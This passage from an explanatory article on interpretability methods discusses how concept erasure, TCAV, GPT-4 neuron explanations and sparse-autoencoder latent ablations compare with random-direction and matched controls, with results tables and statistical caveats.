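| Word prediction, random directions removed | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| Word prediction, property removed | 61.9% | 94.2% |
| Word prediction, property removed and labels given back | 97.3% | 97.0% |

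Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases start did not lower accuracy, although the probe could easily detect it. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing this phrase-start information lowered accuracy by just under one point, compared with a quarter of a point for random directions. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

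Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions of determiners, such as "the", much more than its predictions of nouns. With hidden words, accuracy on determiners was 83.5% after removing random directions and 16.6% after removing part of speech. For nouns, the figures were 38.9% and 34.3%. This difference fits the property removed, because knowing that a hidden word is a determiner leaves few candidates, compared with thousands for a noun. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

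The last row of the table is another control, for *selectivity*. Removing part of speech may also remove other information correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the word-prediction step, which should restore accuracy if only part of speech was missing. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%, partly because of the extra training. The same labels and training added three to four points even when nothing had been removed, so 97.3% is about what a full recovery would give.

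Both controls fail when the method removes too many dimensions. For grammatical dependencies, it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions also lowered accuracy to 12.3%, which left little room for a difference. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to only 73.8%, so the method must have removed other useful information.

The random control matches the number of directions but not their variance. The probe's directions could hold more or less variance than random ones, because a good classifier doesn't need high-variance directions. The selectivity test partly makes up for this, but would be more convincing if it were also run after removing random directions. If supplying the part-of-speech labels also repaired equally severe damage from that removal, the repair would be weak evidence that the missing information was part of speech.

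*LEACE* (2023) introduces an erasure method that removes less than an earlier one, SAL, and compares the two on autoregressive language models. Erasing part of speech made the models' predictions much worse, while erasing a random subspace had little or no effect. SAL did much more damage than LEACE in every model, which the paper attributes to the loss of other useful features. Using SAL alone would therefore have led to an overestimate of how much the models depend on part of speech. Random directions can't reveal this problem because they don't show what else a method removes along with the concept.

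### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a classifier is to a concept without removing anything. To test whether an image network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images, and record their activation vectors in one layer.
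2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the *concept activation vector* *v*.
3. For each zebra image *x*, compute the directional derivative S(x) = g(x) · v. The gradient *g(x)* lists how fast the network's score for "zebra" rises with each neuron's activation, so *S(x)* is how fast it rises along *v*.
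4. Compute the share of zebra images for which *S(x)* is positive. This is the TCAV score.

A score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra image, and a score near 0 means that the move lowers it for almost every image.

The classifier in step 2 produces a direction for any set of images, even a meaningless set. The researcher therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same striped images and a new set of random images each time. A two-sided *t*-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, this test rejected "dotted" as a concept for zebras even though "dotted" had a high TCAV score.

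A single random direction can easily score near 0 or 1 rather than about 0.5. If the gradients of all zebra images point the same way, a random *v* has a positive dot product with all of them or with none. The table shows how often a random direction has an extreme score in the more general case where each gradient is a shared vector plus independent noise spread evenly over many dimensions.

| Typical cosine between two images' gradients | Random directions that score below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
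|---|---|
| 0.94 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1% |

At a cosine of 0.5, all scores from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The average score is 0.5 in every row because reversing a direction turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, but estimating this average accurately takes many directions. If every score is 0 or 1, the standard error of the average is 0.16 with ten directions and 0.02 with 500.

A weakness of the 500 runs is that they all share the same concept images. Suppose the "concept" is itself a random set of images, and each run compares it with a new random set of the same size. Suppose also that *v* is the difference between the two sets' means and all zebra gradients are identical. A run then scores 1 if the concept set lies farther along the gradient than the comparison set, and 0 otherwise. A concept set that lies unusually far along will score 1 in most of its 500 runs. Across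 random concept sets, the average score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so about 90% of these meaningless sets would be significant under the *t*-test.

A stricter control is to repeat the whole procedure with many random sets in place of the striped images, and check where the average score for "striped" falls among their averages. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) does part of this by training vectors to separate pairs of random sets and comparing their scores with the concept's, usually from 30 runs, using Welch's *t*-test. It measures the average random score instead of assuming it is 0.5, though it reports that the average is often very close to that. The concept images stay the same in every run, so an unusual set of them could still pass the test by chance.

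A score based only on the signs of the sensitivities *S(x)* can remain unstable even with more images. If a concept has no real influence, *S(x)* is close to zero, so tiny errors can still flip its sign even as more images make the concept vector more stable (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026). Averaging over several vectors helps, but splitting a fixed number of images among them makes each vector noisier. *α-TCAV* instead replaces the yes-or-no count with the normal cumulative distribution function Φ(αS), a smooth curve whose steepness depends on α, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. This makes the score more reproducible, but the comparison with random concepts is still needed.

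### Do neuron explanations pick out the neurons that matter?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied a causal test to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. The comparisons included random neurons but no random directions.

The test swaps activations between two prompts, as in the RAVEL editing test. In one task, the model completes a sentence about a person born in 1937 and a war that took place a few years earlier or later. If a group of neurons represents the year, copying their values from a prompt with a different year should change the answer accordingly. The study chose neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations of them matched the concept, by how strongly their activity correlated with tokens for the concept, or at random.

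Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. On numbers, they did better than random neurons but far worse than neurons chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The explanations are therefore a poor guide to which neurons matter most. The study found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

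Random neurons were also a strong baseline for predicting when a concept is present if a linear probe could combine 16 of them. The probe's F1 score was 0.69 with random neurons and 0.73 with neurons that had matching explanations. For a single neuron without further training, the explanations had an F1 score of 0.56, which fell to 0.00 when the study paired them with random neurons.

A control that uses random neurons can't test whether the neuron basis is special, because every neuron belongs to that basis. Swapping activations along an equal number of random directions could test this, but only for part of a layer, since all of a layer's neurons together span the same space as an equal number of perpendicular random directions.

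### Ablating SAE latents against matched controls

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated small sets of latents in Gemma-2-2B. For each of four tasks, they chose the latents that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples. They compared each set with 20 random sets of other latents, matched on size, activation frequency and average strength. The results are for a TopK SAE, on examples the model originally answered correctly.

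| Task | Latents ablated | Accuracy, chosen latents ablated | Accuracy, matched latents ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Finding the label for a set of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying a made-up rule | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Ablating the chosen latents hurt performance more than ablating the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, though the smallest gap, for copying with a ReLU SAE, was only 2.6 points. Since the controls are also latents, the experiment shows that the chosen latents matter more to these tasks than similarly active ones, but not that SAE latents are better units than random directions.

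Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested latents tied to a single token. Ablating one lowered the model's score for its token significantly more than ablating control latents of similar strength in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. Among the least active quarter of the latents, the effect size was between 0.27 and 0.43. An effect size of 0.27 means that if a single-token latent and a control are paired at random, ablating the single-token latent lowers the score more about 64% of the time.

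Part of this result follows from how Cho and colleagues chose the latents. They looked for decoder directions close to a token's embedding, and one could expect removing such a direction to affect that token. They therefore also used controls that were similarly aligned with the embeddings, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests.

Some latents that seem to suppress private information fail when compared with random directions. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to stop three language models from revealing names, email addresses and other private details in synthetic medical notes. In each of 36 cases, they chose the latent that most reduced the probability of the private detail and subtracted twice its contribution. Judged by probability alone, 17 cases looked successful. Only one passed a stricter test, which also required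 the latent's effects on the detail's probability and on its rank among possible outputs to be at least five times those of same-sized changes in random directions.

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, pushes in random directions had a larger average effect than the chosen latent for all four kinds of detail. For names at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, the result depended on the control. The latent had a larger effect than isotropic directions, but a smaller effect than 14 of 20 decoder directions drawn at random from the same SAE. In the successful case, names at layer 16 of the same model, the latent had a larger effect than all 20 random decoder directions.

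Lee and colleagues also ablated latents chosen without reference to the private details' probability, and report that 97.3% were indistinguishable from random directions. They compared how much of the model's memory of a detail remained after each ablation. For email addresses in Llama, ablating random directions barely changed the memory effect, from 3.560 to 3.559, so a latent with no effect would also count as indistinguishable. The result therefore shows that few of these latents removed much of the memory, but not that random directions could remove it equally well.
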